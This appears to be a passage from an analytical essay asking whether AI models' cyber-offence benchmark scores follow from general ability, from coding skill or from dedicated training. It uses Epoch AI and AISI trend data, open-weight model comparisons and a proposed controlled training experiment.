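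GPT-5.5 is the easier case because Epoch AI gives it a general ECI, which is 158.7. The trend for its release date was 160.1, so at 14 points a year GPT-5.5 is a little over a month behind. However, Epoch AI fitted this trend to record-setting models up to June 2026, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Refitting it to the 11 record-setting reasoning models released before April gives a forecast of 159.4, which puts GPT-5.5 less than a month behind.

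GPT-5.5 was therefore about level with the general trend and 3 months ahead of the cyber trend. Its cyber lead may reflect something beyond general ability, as OpenAI had been training models to find vulnerabilities since GPT‑5.3‑Codex. But the general score has a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5, so GPT-5.5 could have been 1 month ahead of the general trend, which is also the low end of its estimated lead on the cyber trend.

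Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch AI's general table. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the lead equals about 5 months of progress, and it seems general ability could account for most of the 7 months.

But Epoch AI's cyber trend covers all developers, while Anthropic's line covers only Claude models. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that system card, defends comparing Claude models only with each other. That is sensible for judging Anthropic's own progress, but here it makes the general lead look too large. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were all 2 to 4 points below Epoch AI's general trend. If Anthropic's line is about 3 points below that trend, Mythos Preview was only 2 or 3 months ahead in general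 ability, and subtracting this from its cyber lead leaves 4 or 5 months. This figure is rough because the two indices use different tests.

A forecast from coding scores alone would probably leave less of the cyber result unexplained. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude do better on software tests than their general ECI predicts. If Mythos Preview follows that pattern, a coding forecast fitted to all developers' models would have predicted a higher cyber score for it than the general forecast did. A forecast fitted only to Claude models would already account for Claude's usual coding advantage, so the analyst has to choose the comparison group before looking at the result.

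### Similar doubling times

AISI's doubling times are close, at 4.7 months for cyber tasks and 4.2 for software tasks, but we can't infer from them that one skill drives the other.

Suppose the software horizon S completely determines the cyber horizon C, through

C = k·S^β

where k and β are constants. Whenever S doubles, C is multiplied by 2^β, so the doubling times are related by

T(cyber) = T(software)/β

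If β is 0.5, the cyber horizon doubles every 8.4 months, half as fast as the software horizon, even though nothing else affects it. Two skills that developers train separately can also double at the same rate if the budgets for both grow equally fast. Doubling times of 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 months for software imply a β of about 0.9 if there is a link of this form, but they aren't evidence that the link exists.

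The match between cyber and software doubling times also depends on when the estimates were made and what period they cover. AISI's earlier cyber estimate of 8 months, compared with 4.2 months for software, would have suggested that AI's hacking ability was falling steadily behind its programming ability. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research's doubling time is 9.8 months when measured from 2019 and 5.7 months when measured from 2024.

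A more useful test is whether the same models are ahead of trend on both curves. If a model has twice the expected cyber horizon, it is 4.7 months ahead on AISI's trend, and the test is whether it is also about 4 months ahead on METR's. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the cyber trend. Including Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months, so that model was above trend in software as well. This is some evidence that cyber and software scores are linked beyond their shared time trend, but it comes from one model, whose cyber horizon AISI's tasks were too short to measure properly.

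### Open-weight models

Comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones tests the relation without extrapolating a trend. Open-weight models usually perform like closed models released some months earlier. If general ability accounts for both cyber and coding scores, an open-weight model should be about as far behind on cyber tests as on general ones.

Whether open-weight models lag further behind closed models on cyber than in general depends on how the general lag is measured. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, and its *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months in October. But the same general gap was 8 ECI points, which is nearly 7 months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The four-month figure counts the months since a closed model reached the same score, while the 7-month figure converts the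 gap in points, and the two estimates also cover different models. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly from photos, so a 7-month cyber lag needn't have anything to do with coding.

Comparing individual models avoids some of these problems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models on 70 short cyber tasks and on "The Last Ones", and looked for the closed models they most resembled. The numbers in brackets are general ECI scores from Epoch AI.

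| Open-weight model | Closest match on short cyber tasks | Closest match on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (152.0) | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (149.2) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

General ability predicts these matches fairly well. GLM-5.2's general score is between those of its two cyber matches, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's is within a point of its match on the short tasks. But both models did slightly better on short tasks than their general scores suggest, and worse on the long attack.

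GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI points out that a model could stall this way because it lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or because it lacks the agentic ability to keep planning and working over a long task. A tester could tell these apart by starting the model at step 12 with the earlier work done. If it then succeeds, it probably stalled because it couldn't sustain a long task, and it should show the same weakness on long tasks unrelated to security. AISI considers its results on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

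CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found the opposite pattern of lags. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but on cyber tests it was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It was also significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software engineering test. Similar cyber performance despite weaker coding is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the transfer account, in which the coding score alone determines the cyber score. It is less of a problem for the general-ability account, which allows scores on each test to vary somewhat independently.

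Lags measured in months can mislead when the pace of progress changes. An 8-point gap is a lag of about 7 months if the leaders gain 14 points a year, but under 3.5 months if they gain 28. AISI found that the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in most of 2025 and had since shrunk to 4 to 7 months. Faster progress by the leaders could explain part of that drop even if the gap in ability stayed the same.

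### Training experiments

All these comparisons use models that differ in many ways at once. To separate the three accounts, a developer would have to train several versions of one base model. One would get extra coding data, another extra cyber data, a third both, and a fourth neither. A fifth, given the same amount of extra mathematics data, would show whether any effect on cyber scores is specific to coding data. Every version should get the same amount of training and take both tests with the same agent software, token budget and number of attempts.

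| Account | Effect of extra coding data on the cyber score | Effect of extra mathematics on the cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Rises if the model becomes abler in general | Rises by as much for the same general gain |
| Transfer | Rises clearly | Rises much less |
| Separate training | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

None of the developers discussed here has published such an experiment, but three releases come close to parts of it.

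Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, says that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's own tests showed the biggest jumps in agentic coding and cybersecurity. A bigger base model can't be the reason that both rose, but unless Z.ai says how much of the extra training involved security, the result fits all three accounts. How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models in cybersecurity also depends on the test. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%, yet Epoch AI's Cyber ECI places it 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

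Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to an attempt to separate the two skills, because Anthropic tried to reduce its cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic reports notable gains over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, but Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, about the same as the 74% that Epoch AI uses for Opus 4.6. This is consistent with the efforts having worked. However, Anthropic hasn't published scores for a version trained without them, and the CyberGym score might have barely changed anyway. When Anthropic chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5, it described Opus 4.7 as the more capable model, apparently at cyber tasks, although both have a general ECI of 155.9. The efforts therefore don't seem to have left Opus 4.7 unusually weak at hacking for its general level.

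Claude Opus 5 comes closest to a version without cyber training. Anthropic judged it comparable to Mythos 5 on many general evaluations, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploitation as a deliberate result of its training. If so, targeted training matters a good deal for exploitation, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview's skills as a by-product. Differences in size or other training could also explain the gap, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are separate models, not two versions of one base model.

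A proper experiment would have its own practical problems. Small models are cheap to train, but most would score near zero on a serious hacking test. Measurement noise could also hide small gains. On a test with 500 tasks, the difference between two versions that both score about 50% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the experiment would reliably detect a gain of 9 points but usually miss one of 3. Random differences between training runs would add to the error, so the developer should train each version more than once.

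The hardest part may be deciding what counts as coding data, because public code contains many security patches. The developer could train one more version of the model with those patches replaced by an equal amount of other code. If the cyber gain disappears, the apparent transfer from coding came largely from unlabelled security training.
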